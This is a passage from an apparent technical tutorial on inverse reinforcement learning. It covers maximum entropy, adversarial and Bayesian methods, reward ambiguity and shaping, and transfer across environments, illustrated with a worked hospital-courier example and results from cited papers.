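where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all trajectories. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1. The multipliers w, which began as a device for enforcing the match, act as reward weights.

To find them, the algorithm maximises the likelihood of the recordings. The average log-likelihood per trip is

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w)

Differentiating log Z(w) gives the model's own average feature counts, so the gradient of L is

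f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or expert feature counts minus model feature counts. If the model crosses the ward more often than the couriers do, the gradient for crossing is negative and the weight falls. When actions have predictable results, L has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

In the hospital, with crossing as the only feature, f is 1 for a trip through the ward and 0 for a trip round it, and the model crosses with probability exp(w) / (1 + exp(w)). The couriers' average is 0.05. Starting from a weight of 0 and adding the whole gradient each time (a step size of 1) gives these values:

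| Updates made | Weight for crossing | Model crosses in | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 38.9% | −0.34 |
| 2 | −0.79 | 31.2% | −0.26 |
| 10 | −1.97 | 12.2% | −0.07 |
| 20 | −2.45 | 7.9% | −0.03 |
| Limit | −2.94 | 5% | 0 |

The gradient reaches zero when the model predicts crossing in 5 per cent of trips, which happens at w = −ln 19, or about −2.94. This matches the penalty calculated directly from the log-odds, assuming that couriers ignore the number of steps. Iteration is unnecessary with one feature and two routes, but it works the same way with hundreds of features, where the weights cannot be calculated directly from the log-odds.

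Unlike feature matching, this method fixes the size of the reward, because assuming β = 1 ties each weight to how often the experts depart from it. For the same reason, perfect experts cause trouble. If the couriers had gone round in all 100 trips, the gradient would stay negative at every weight and the penalty would grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation method that has roughly the effect of regularisation, which discourages large weights. With a regularisation strength of 0.01 per unit of weight, the penalty would stop at 4.6, where the model crosses in 1 per cent of trips. At 0.001, it would reach 6.9. The recordings would then support a large penalty, but the regularisation would determine its exact value. A designer who picks experts for their high standards is quite likely to meet this problem.

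### Many routes and uncertain outcomes

The gradient requires the model's average feature counts, but there are soon too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes through the states. For each state, a backward pass from the destination sums exp(return) over all ways of finishing from there. An action's share of that total is the probability that the model takes it. A forward pass then applies these probabilities step by step from the start of the journey, which gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the average feature counts.

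Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. It can fail in cases like the ward door that jams one time in four. With this door, crossing takes 6.5 steps on average, and the detour takes 8. If couriers care only about steps, a model based on expected return with β = 1 predicts that they cross in 82 per cent of trips. The approximation instead averages exp(return). Lucky trips dominate that average, which raises the prediction to 98 per cent. The later causal entropy version, the third of the expert models that Skalse and Abate compared, removes this bias by basing each choice on expected return.

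Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model taxi drivers. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each of more than 300,000 road segments by 22 features, such as road type, speed and number of lanes. To save time, they considered only reasonably good routes. They fitted the weights to roughly 1,850 trips and tested them on 7,403 others. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Maximum margin planning scored 75.3 per cent, and predicting the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent. Travel time alone therefore predicts most of a taxi route, and the other learned preferences add about six percentage points. The test measures only how well the model predicts routes, and different rewards can predict them equally well.

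The same comparison included a model that applies the exponential formula to single actions, as Bayesian IRL does. It scored 77.3 per cent, so the practical difference was small, but the two models can infer different rewards from the same trips. Suppose couriers choose at a junction between crossing the ward and taking a detour, and the detour then splits into two equally good routes. If nothing favours any of the three routes, the probability of crossing the ward is a third under the maximum entropy model and a half under the action-level model. If couriers cross in 5 per cent of trips, the inferred penalty for crossing is 2.25 under the maximum entropy model and 2.94 under the action-level model.

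Ziebart and colleagues consider the action-level result a defect because routes with equal rewards get unequal probabilities. Their objection is persuasive when the detours are really different routes. But if the detours differ only in which side of a corridor the courier walks on, counting them separately lowers the inferred penalty for no good reason. The designer therefore has to decide which routes count as separate options before fitting the reward.

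### Adversarial training for neural-network rewards

The two passes need a list of states and known dynamics. A robot that navigates by camera has neither, and its designer may not be able to list the relevant features. A neural network can represent the reward in this case, but the sum Z(w) becomes too large to compute. Instead of computing it, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train two components against each other in alternation.

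One component is the agent's policy π. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given action came from an expert and not from the agent. Its formula is

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a neural network. The agent's own probability is known and goes straight into the formula, so f has to account for the experts' side of the comparison. Training repeats four steps:

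1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train f so that D separates the experts' actions from the agent's.
3. Give the agent the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method.

Suppose that, at the junction before the ward, the agent crosses half the time and the couriers cross 5 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of recordings from each, a perfectly trained discriminator gives a crossing a probability D of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9 per cent, of having come from a courier. It gives a detour 66 per cent. The agent's reward is therefore −2.30 for crossing and +0.64 for going round, so training moves it towards the detour. The value of f is −3.00 for crossing and −0.05 for going round, a difference of −2.94. This matches the maximum entropy result, as expected, because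 Fu and colleagues prove that their method solves the causal entropy problem. When the agent crosses as often as the couriers do, D is one half everywhere and the adversarial training ends.

The f in this formula is not yet a portable reward. It equals the logarithm of the experts' probability of each action, so it penalises the turn at the junction although the patients are further along the corridor. Fu and colleagues therefore divide it into two networks:

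f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The network h accounts for expected future reward, and the designer keeps g as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g equals the true reward plus a constant. This also requires the building's states to be sufficiently connected, which holds if the robot can get from any square to any other and can wait in each.

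Fu and colleagues checked this in random environments with 16 states, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. They recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but not when it also depended on the action. However, restricting g to states can make the agent imitate the expert less well. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the restricted version scored 892, the unrestricted version 1,840 and the expert 1,811. On Swimmer, another simulation, the restriction made almost no difference.

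These tests used 50 demonstrations per task, from trained programs rather than people. Fu and colleagues also tried an earlier design in which the discriminator judges whole trajectories. With the same amount of data, it failed on every task except the simplest, balancing a pendulum, because a discriminator that sees whole trajectories easily memorises them. Judging single actions gives the discriminator many more examples.

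Fifty demonstrations is a modest number, but the agent also has to practise in the environment between discriminator updates. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that reinforcement learning often needs thousands or millions of steps, so it is slower and uses more resources than supervised copying. Adversarial IRL needs this practice to learn the reward, and training a new agent on g afterwards takes more practice and can give poor results. A hospital would have to provide a simulator, because a robot would cross the ward many times while learning.

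### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy and adversarial IRL both return a single reward, even when the recordings fit a wide range of rewards almost equally well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead derive a probability for every possible reward R:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the recordings. The factor before it comes from the action-level model of the expert. Multiplying the two and scaling the result to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

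Suppose the designer initially considers every crossing rate for the couriers, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally likely. After 95 detours and 5 crossings, the penalty has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 2.1 and 3.8. With equal weights, the robot takes the detour only if the penalty is above 4, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. If this reading of the couriers is right, more recordings would probably not change the robot's route. The designer could not have concluded this from the single estimate of 2.94.

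The method also works with perfect experts. If ten recorded trips include no crossings, maximum entropy without regularization to keep the weights small gives an infinite penalty, while the posterior gives a range from 0.9 to 6.1. Ten trips contain little information, so much of that range comes from the prior, but its width shows the designer that the penalty is still uncertain.

Real problems have too many possible rewards to score them all, so most methods sample rewards by Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a sampler that starts from a random reward, then repeatedly generates a random neighbour of the current reward and uses a probabilistic rule to decide whether to move to it. With a suitable rule, the sampler visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule needs only the ratio between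 two rewards' probabilities, so there is no need to calculate the total over all rewards.

If the agent needs one reward to train on, the designer can average the sampled rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed that optimising this average minimises the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy, because a policy's return, averaged over the possible rewards, equals its return under the average reward. The average may not suit a designer who wants to avoid a small chance of a very bad result, and that designer should keep the individual samples.

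The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the original approach has to work out optimal behaviour under each new candidate reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the order. It samples Q-values, the expected returns of actions, and then calculates the reward that would produce them, which is much simpler than solving for optimal behaviour. The paper reports better scaling than the original sampler and presents the first method of this kind for continuous state spaces.

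Another approach, variational inference, approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a family of distributions chosen in advance. It is usually faster than sampling, but its uncertainty estimates may be wrong. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to choose which demonstration to request next, which depends on knowing what is still uncertain. The paper found one variational method's estimates unreliable for this purpose and used sampling instead, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 collected samples. It reran the sampler from scratch each time a demonstration arrived.

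The most recent assessment, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still finds that sampling scales poorly as the number of unknowns grows. It also reports that a 2023 method, which learns the joint density of rewards and demonstrations in order to solve fewer reinforcement learning problems, can handle only very small problems. It criticises another method for tying the posterior to a single estimate of the Q-values, which greatly understates how uncertain the reward is. The paper instead proposes modelling the uncertainty over Q-values directly and deriving the rewards from them. Its assessment of competing methods isn't neutral, since it is arguing for a new one, but its finding about scaling agrees with the 2024 and 2025 work.

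### Choosing a method

Maximum entropy suits a designer who can list the features and has a map of the environment. The taxi study showed that it works on a large map, provided that the results of actions are mostly predictable. It also produces weights that people can read and question. Ziebart and colleagues converted theirs into seconds of motorway driving at 65 miles per hour and found that each extra road segment counted as 1.4 seconds. A hospital could similarly express its penalty in steps and ask the couriers whether the figure seems right. In theory, the error from having few recordings grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding a doubtful feature requires few extra recordings.

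Adversarial IRL makes sense when the robot sees the building through a camera and nobody can say in advance which parts of the image matter. The designer has to accept a reward that can't be read as a list of weights, and needs a simulator where the agent can practise.

Bayesian IRL is most useful when recordings are scarce or expensive, or when a wrong penalty would do serious harm. Inferring the hospital's single penalty takes almost no computing. Sampling may still be practical with a few dozen features, but there is much less reason to trust the uncertainty estimates from published methods when a large network computes the reward from images.

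Most research on imitation uses methods other than IRL. Of the 31 papers that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis chose for their 2025 survey, five use IRL. The four most recent, from 2022 to 2024, all learn from fixed recordings without letting the agent practise in the environment. This approach would remove the need for a hospital simulator while the reward is being learned.

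## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

In the hospital calculations so far, the only unknown was the penalty for crossing the ward. If the value of a step is also unknown, the same 100 trips fit infinitely many rewards. Let a step be worth s points and a crossing c points. A trip through the ward returns 4s + c and a trip round it returns 8s, so the detour is worth 4s − c more to the couriers. With β = 1, their 95 detours give an estimate of 2.94 for this difference but don't otherwise limit s and c.

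Two solutions match earlier interpretations of the trips: s = 0 and c = −2.94 for couriers who care only about the patients, and s = −1 and c = −6.94 for couriers who also dislike walking. A third solution is s = 1 and c = 1.06, where couriers mildly enjoy crossing the ward but enjoy walking so much that they usually take the long way. The third is absurd, but it predicts the same 95 detours, and a million more recordings from this hospital would not count against it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that if two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories, no method using only the trajectories can distinguish them.

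### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

The crudest ambiguity comes from assuming that experts always act optimally. A reward then fits if, in every state, the expert's action does at least as well as every other action. A reward of zero everywhere fits, because all actions tie. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original proposal was to require the expert's policy to beat alternative policies by a margin, an idea Abbeel and Ng later used. Kim and colleagues suggest also discouraging rewards that make actions no demonstrator took look optimal. The noisily rational model excludes the zero reward without an extra rule, because it predicts that couriers with nothing to gain or lose would cross the ward half the time.

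Many theorems show that IRL can recover a reward up to an added constant, but they apply to processes that never end. In such a process, a courier who arrives early keeps collecting the constant, so a slower route doesn't collect more of it. The hospital's trips end. A constant of −1 per step therefore subtracts 4 points from the route through the ward and 8 from the route round it, which changes which route is better. The designer can remove the freedom to add a constant by fixing the reward after delivery at zero.

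Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. The noisily rational model fixes the scale only because the designer assumes a value for β.

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, the name for adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward, as in the earlier example of a wrong discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to speed up training with extra rewards. The added terms almost all cancel along a trajectory of T steps:

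Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is zero at the destination, the total reward of every trip from the same starting point changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so their ranking does not change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer knows certain things about the dynamics.

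The hospital's three solutions differ only by shaping. Changing (0, −2.94) to (−1, −6.94) adds −1 for each step and −4 for a crossing, a total of −8 on either route.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even when the data is unlimited. The behaviour of a noisily rational expert with a known β determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Recorded trajectories also give no information about the reward in unreachable states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, where the reward is determined up to shaping and changes that the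 expert's trajectories have zero probability of encountering.

An expert who always takes the best action leaves far more open. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward R fits such an expert if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions. Here Ψ serves as a new estimate of how good each state is. The inequality requires every other action to fall short and places no limit on how far. If the couriers had gone round in all 100 trips, and steps did not matter to them, the penalty for crossing could be a thousandth of a point or a million. The reward is also almost free in places that an optimal expert could have visited but didn't, provided that no route into them becomes attractive.

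The experts' occasional lapses are therefore useful, as they were in the maximum entropy method. Errors are also useful when the designer asks couriers to compare two trips. If the couriers always name the better trip, the designer learns only the order, but if they err more often when the trips are close in value, the designer can also infer the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

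### Which ambiguities matter after R_env is added

An ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour would lead the agent to behave in the same way. Skalse and colleagues find that most ambiguities are harmless in this sense for agents that optimise the learned reward alone. Agents that optimise the sum of the learned reward and the environment's reward have to be considered separately.

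Shaping still passes. If F is a shaping term with potential Φ, then

(1 − λ) R_env + λ (R_val + F) = [(1 − λ) R_env + λ R_val] + λF

and λF is itself a shaping term, with potential λΦ. The sum with the shaped reward is only a shaped version of the sum the designer wanted, so both have the same best policy. This holds for any λ, provided that the agent has the dynamics and discount factor assumed when the reward was learned. Redistribution between outcomes passes for a similar reason, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

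In the hospital, each of the three solutions favours the detour by 2.94 points, and R_env favours crossing by 4. With equal weights, the robot therefore crosses, whichever solution the designer adds to R_env. A penalty of 6.94 sent the robot round in the earlier calculation because the designer took only the crossing penalty from the second solution and dropped its −1 per step, which R_env already penalises. Dropping that term is not shaping, since it removes 4 points of penalty from crossing and 8 from the detour. To drop it, the designer needs a reason to think that the couriers weigh steps as R_env does. Learning only a correction to a known task reward relies on the same assumption.

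Scale fails the test. Multiplying R_val by c has the same effect on the best policy as changing its weight from λ to

λ′ = λc / (1 − λ + λc)

The scale of R_val sets how much of the task the robot will give up for the couriers' standards. With λ = 0.5, making R_val twice as large as it should be has the same effect as setting λ to two thirds with a correctly scaled reward. This is why, on the standards-alone reading, the robot's route changed when β went from 1 to 0.5. The route switches at a β of about 0.74, and the trips don't show whether the couriers' β is above or below that value.

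Even when the expert is optimal, many rewards fit its behaviour, and some of them fail to keep the agent to the expert's choices once R_env is added. Suppose the expert's action beats an alternative by δ points under R_val, and the alternative beats the expert's action by g points under R_env, counting later rewards in both cases. If this choice determines the rest of the trip, an agent maximising λR_val + (1 − λ)R_env departs from the expert whenever (1 − λ)g is greater than λδ. The expert's choice shows only that δ is positive, so for any fixed λ, some rewards that fit the behaviour make the agent follow the expert and others make it depart. R_env may also lead the agent into places the expert avoided, where the expert's behaviour barely constrains R_val.

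| Change to R_val | When behaviour cannot exclude it | Effect on the sum, with dynamics and discount unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with zero | The designer assumes optimal experts | R_env alone decides |
| Multiplying it by a positive number | β is unknown, or the designer assumes optimal experts | Same as a change in λ |
| Potential shaping | Always | None |
| Moving reward between outcomes of one action | Whenever the reward depends on the outcome | None |
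| Changing it in places nobody can reach | Always | None |
| Any other change that keeps the best actions | The designer assumes optimal experts | Can reverse the agent's choice |

### A recovery check in Pac-Man

An experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues shows how large the harmful ambiguities can be. Before learning any constraints, they tested their IRL method on the known reward of the video game Pac-Man. They trained an agent on that reward, recorded 100 trajectories and ran feature matching on them. The features were the four events that earn or lose points. They left out the game's 1-point penalty per step. The last column of the table shows the recovered weights, rescaled so that a dot is worth 10, as in the game.

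| Event | True weight | Recovered weight × 1,000 | Recovered weight, with a dot worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.44 | 10 |
| Winning | 500 | 138.80 | 569 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282.49 | 1,158 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −3,890 |

Noothigattu and colleagues judged that the recovered weights, once scaled, lead to almost the same optimal policy as the true ones. This is plausible, because under both sets of weights a good player clears the dots, eats ghosts when it safely can and avoids dying. But a ghost is worth 20 dots in the real game and about 116 under the recovered weights, and the penalty for losing is nearly eight times as large as it should be.

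If a designer adds a penalty of 500 for each ghost eaten, the agent loses a net 300 points per ghost under the true weights, so it would generally leave ghosts alone. Under the recovered weights, with a dot worth 10, it still gains 658 points per ghost and would go on eating them. The two rewards lead to nearly the same play on their own, but adding the same penalty to both makes the agent treat ghosts in opposite ways.

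Rescaling the learned weights cannot fix this, because their ratios are wrong. When Noothigattu and colleagues later combined a learned reward with the game's reward, they scaled the learned one so that the sizes of its weights added up to about the same total as the game's. Under that rule, the weights in the table would make a ghost worth 249 points, which is close to the true value, but a dot worth only 2.15. The ratios were wrong even under favourable conditions, with the right features and a demonstrator program trained on the true reward. A designer with human couriers and a guessed list of features should expect ratios no better than these.

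### Why shaping does harm when the dynamics change

Shaping was harmless in the sum provided the robot works where the couriers made their trips. Whether it is harmless elsewhere depends on how the designer stored the reward.

Suppose that a left turn at a junction leads into a corridor to the ward, a right turn leads to the detour, and the couriers' true penalty for entering the ward is 6.94. A potential of −6.94 on the corridor and zero everywhere else moves this penalty one step earlier, from entering the ward to turning left. Every trip has the same total as before, so we can't tell from the recordings which version is right.

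Builders then swap the corridors, so a left turn now leads to the detour. If the designer stored the penalty under "turn left at the junction", it now applies to the detour. With equal weights, the robot receives 2 − 6.94 = −4.94 for the detour and 6 for crossing, so it crosses. Storing the penalty under "move from the junction into the ward corridor" avoids this problem because the penalty still applies to entering the ward corridor. Shaping in its original form depends on the next state and preserves the best policy under any dynamics. When a reward depends only on the state and action, its shaping terms are calculated from the next state in the old building, so they stop cancelling when that next state changes.

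Letting the reward depend on the next state has its own danger, because the learned reward can shift a penalty between outcomes without changing its average. For example, if a ward door jams one time in four and the true penalty for trying it is 6.94, a penalty of 2.94 when the door opens and 18.94 when it jams has the same average, so it fits the couriers' behaviour equally well. After the hospital repairs the door, a robot using this learned penalty always incurs 2.94. Crossing then gives it 6 − 2.94 = 3.06 and going round gives it 2, so it crosses, although under the true penalty crossing would give only 6 − 6.94 = −0.94.

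Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average reward one chooses for each state and action whose dynamics have changed, some reward function that fits the old behaviour produces those averages in the new environment. If enough of the building changes, the recordings guarantee nothing about R_val there. The proof requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome. Fu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the current state in one version of adversarial IRL. This removes both problems under suitable conditions, but it excludes standards that concern the action itself.

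The three solutions for the hospital also predict different behaviour in a new layout. As before, a detour of 10 extra steps distinguishes couriers who care only about patients from those who also dislike walking. Couriers who love walking would almost always take the detour.

### Learning from experts in several environments

Because of that disagreement, trips in a second hospital can determine s and c, which no number of trips in the first could do alone. Suppose couriers with the same reward work in a second hospital, where the detour adds 10 steps and they take it on 4.5 per cent of trips. Then 10s − c = −3.06. Subtracting the first hospital's equation, 4s − c = 2.94, gives 6s = −6, so s = −1 and c = −6.94.

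*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition for identifying the reward from experts who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus (the causal entropy model). One expert's behaviour leaves one free number per state, the potential. Two experts in environments with the same |S| states leave 2|S| free numbers. Because the experts share a reward, each state-action pair gives an equation linking these numbers. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this system has 2|S| − 1 independent equations (rank 2|S| − 1). The remaining free number is the constant, which no behaviour can reveal in this setting.

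A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute this rank before recording any experts. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. Sometimes a single environment is enough. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered an action-dependent reward up to a constant from two experts who differed only in their discount factors.

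The condition can never hold if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or a stock market. The time of day is such a variable for a courier on duty round the clock. A bonus of 5 points for every moment of darkness would not change the courier's behaviour in any building, so no set of experts can show whether the bonus exists.

Restricting the reward to a few features can help even then. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard economic model of a firm's investment, with 400 states and productivity that changes regardless of what the firm does. With two experts, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the corresponding condition held and they recovered the weights exactly.

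A designer who only wants good behaviour in one new building needs to know less about the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any more rewards. They illustrate this in a windy grid, where the state includes the wind's direction and the agent cannot influence it. The reward stayed undetermined however many experts they used. But after four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, further experts added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under winds that no expert had encountered.

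What one environment reveals about the reward depends on its layout. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that ambiguity can persist in a single environment even with unlimited ideal feedback, and confirms the dependence on layout in 200 random examples. It also gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first because some ambiguity remains.

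All these conditions assume that the designer knows the experts' policies exactly. Real recordings are finite, so two environments that differ only slightly can satisfy the rank condition and still be of little use. With 100 trips from each hospital, the standard error of s is about 0.11 if the second detour takes 10 extra steps. If it takes 5, the standard error is about 0.55, and the designer can hardly tell whether couriers dislike walking at all.

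Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example with two states and two actions. The experts want to be in one of the states. In the first environment, their actions don't affect which state they end up in, so the opposite of their reward fits their behaviour perfectly. In the second, their actions have a slight effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition, yet the opposite reward still fits almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward does badly by the experts' reward.

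They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping changes that behaviour cannot detect in an environment form a subspace, which is a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions, and different dynamics tilt it differently. The undetectable changes for two experts are those that lie in both subspaces. Constant rewards always do, so the first of the angles between the subspaces is zero. The second, θ₂, measures how well the two environments together pin down the rest. If both experts come within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent trained on it under any dynamics loses at most

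ε = ε̂ / [k sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

under the true reward, where k depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with its controls rearranged. The guarantee is too loose to plan with. For the usual entropy bonus, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4^12, or about 17 million. They note that the bound covers the worst case and that better constants may be possible. They also prove that a reward learned from one expert carries over, with some error, to dynamics close enough to the original, but it may not carry over to dynamics that differ more.

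If demonstrations are expensive, it pays to choose the environments well. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics where the expert should perform next. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. It goes through all the available dynamics in turn until the estimated reward is reliable enough to guide a choice.
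2. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations under the dynamics with the most left to reveal, and updates the estimate.

The algorithm estimates what could be learned from the dynamics by calculating how much the best policy would change if each combination of reward weights changed slightly, and comparing this with the information already collected. If changing a combination has no effect on the policy, as with shaping, that combination cannot be learned under those dynamics. In the hospital, a second detour of 4 extra steps would score poorly because it would repeat what the designer already knows.

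After n rounds, the error on transfer to the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on how many dynamics there are to choose from. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes known features and a known level of expert noise, though an extension covers experts who depart from the model and adds some error. The method makes sense when the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is scarce, which describes a driving simulator much better than a hospital.

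Every result of this kind also assumes that the experts share one reward. If the couriers in the second hospital cared less about sleep, the designer's two equations would still have a solution, but the designer would mistake this difference for a dislike of walking. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert in an environment that changes over time would work as well as two experts. Recording the same couriers before and after a renovation is probably safer.

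### Acting on the average of the rewards that fit

A designer with recordings from only one environment must still train the robot without knowing which of the rewards that fit them is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups existing methods by how they handle this uncertainty. Most pick one reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Cautious methods choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit, but this policy can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. Others minimise the average loss over these rewards by planning with the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir did.

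Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The set of these rewards is unbounded, so it has no average until the designer bounds it. The usual bound lets every entry of the reward range from −1 to 1 and treats all rewards in that box as equally likely. They show that this choice can favour some policies before anyone has observed the expert, because the rewards that make one policy optimal can take up more of the box than those that make another optimal. They construct a different bounded set in which every policy the expert might show has an equal share. For the three standard models of the expert, they derive a formula for the average of the rewards in this set that fit, which they call the reward centroid, and give an efficient algorithm for estimating it from recordings alone.

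In the hospital example, the average reward depends heavily on the bounds placed on s and c. If each can range from −10 to 10, the solutions of 4s − c = 2.94 form a line segment whose midpoint is s = 0.735 and c = 0. This average implies that the couriers enjoy walking and do not mind crossing the ward. A robot that followed it alone would cross the ward in a building where that route was longer, because it would gain reward from the extra steps. If the designer rules out a liking for walking, so that s cannot be positive, the midpoint moves to s = −0.88 and c = −6.47. This common-sense limit matters more than the averaging. Lazzati and Metelli's set corrects the bias between policies, but they designed it for cases where the designer has no such knowledge.

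Averaging also does not give R_val the scale it needs when it is added to the environment's reward. If the couriers never crossed the ward, steps didn't matter to them, and the designer assumed they behaved optimally, any penalty from 0 to the bound B would fit their behaviour, and the average would be B/2. With equal weights on the two rewards, the robot would go round the ward if B were above 8 and cross it if B were below 8.

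## Learning only what the environment's reward leaves out

If the hospital's couriers weigh the length of a trip against patients' sleep, a reward that fully explains their trips already includes a penalty for walking. A designer who then adds R_env penalizes the robot twice for every step.

### Counting the task twice

At β = 1, the reward inferred from the couriers' trips is 2.94 points higher for the detour than for crossing, while R_env is 4 points higher for crossing, so their sum is 1.06 points higher for crossing. A robot using this sum and choosing as noisily as the couriers would take the detour on only 26 per cent of trips, while the couriers take it on 95 per cent.

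Suppose the inferred reward is −1 per step and −6.94 for crossing, so the couriers would take a detour of up to 6.94 extra steps to avoid crossing. Adding R_env changes the reward per step to −2, so the robot accepts a detour of only up to 3.47 extra steps. Raising the weight λ reduces this error, but the robot accepts detours of up to 6.94λ extra steps, which matches the couriers only when λ = 1 and R_env has no weight.

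The designer can detect the error by training the robot on the sum in the building where the couriers made their trips. If the robot goes round much less often than they do, the sum probably counts the task twice. The robot can also go round less often because the couriers ignored the steps and the designer gave their standard too little weight.

### Holding the known reward fixed

The remedy is to put R_env into the model of the expert and infer only what has to be added to it. The probability of a trip is then proportional to exp(β × (R_env return + correction)), where the correction term is the only unknown part of the reward. If the correction is a penalty p for crossing, the couriers' trips give

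β(p − 4) = 2.94, so p = 4 + 2.94/β

The penalty is 9.89 at β = 0.5, 6.94 at β = 1 and 5.47 at β = 2. The only change the maximum entropy algorithm needs to find these values is to include R_env when it predicts the couriers' behaviour. At β = 1, the model initially predicts crossing in 98.2 per cent of trips, and the algorithm lowers the weight for crossing until the model predicts it in 5 per cent.

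A wrong β does less harm here than it did when the designer learned a separate reward and added it. Any positive β the designer assumes gives a penalty above 4, so the robot goes round in the couriers' own hospital. The error matters in other buildings. If the detour takes 6 extra steps, for example, a robot with a penalty of 6.94 goes round, but one with a penalty of 5.47 crosses.

Trips at such a building can determine β. Suppose that couriers with the same standards work at a second site with a detour of 6 extra steps, and go round in 72 per cent of trips. The log-odds there are 0.94, which gives a second equation:

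β(p − 6) = 0.94

Subtracting it from the first leaves 2β = 2, so β = 1 and p = 6.94. This works because the known negative reward for a step provides a unit for measuring reward, which behaviour alone does not. With 100 trips at each site, the standard error is about 0.26 for β and 0.39 for the penalty.

The second site also tests the assumption behind the correction. If the couriers went round in 95 per cent of trips at both sites, the equations would give β = 0 and an unbounded penalty. That result would suggest that the couriers ignore steps or treat patients' sleep as a hard constraint, in which case no finite correction describes them.

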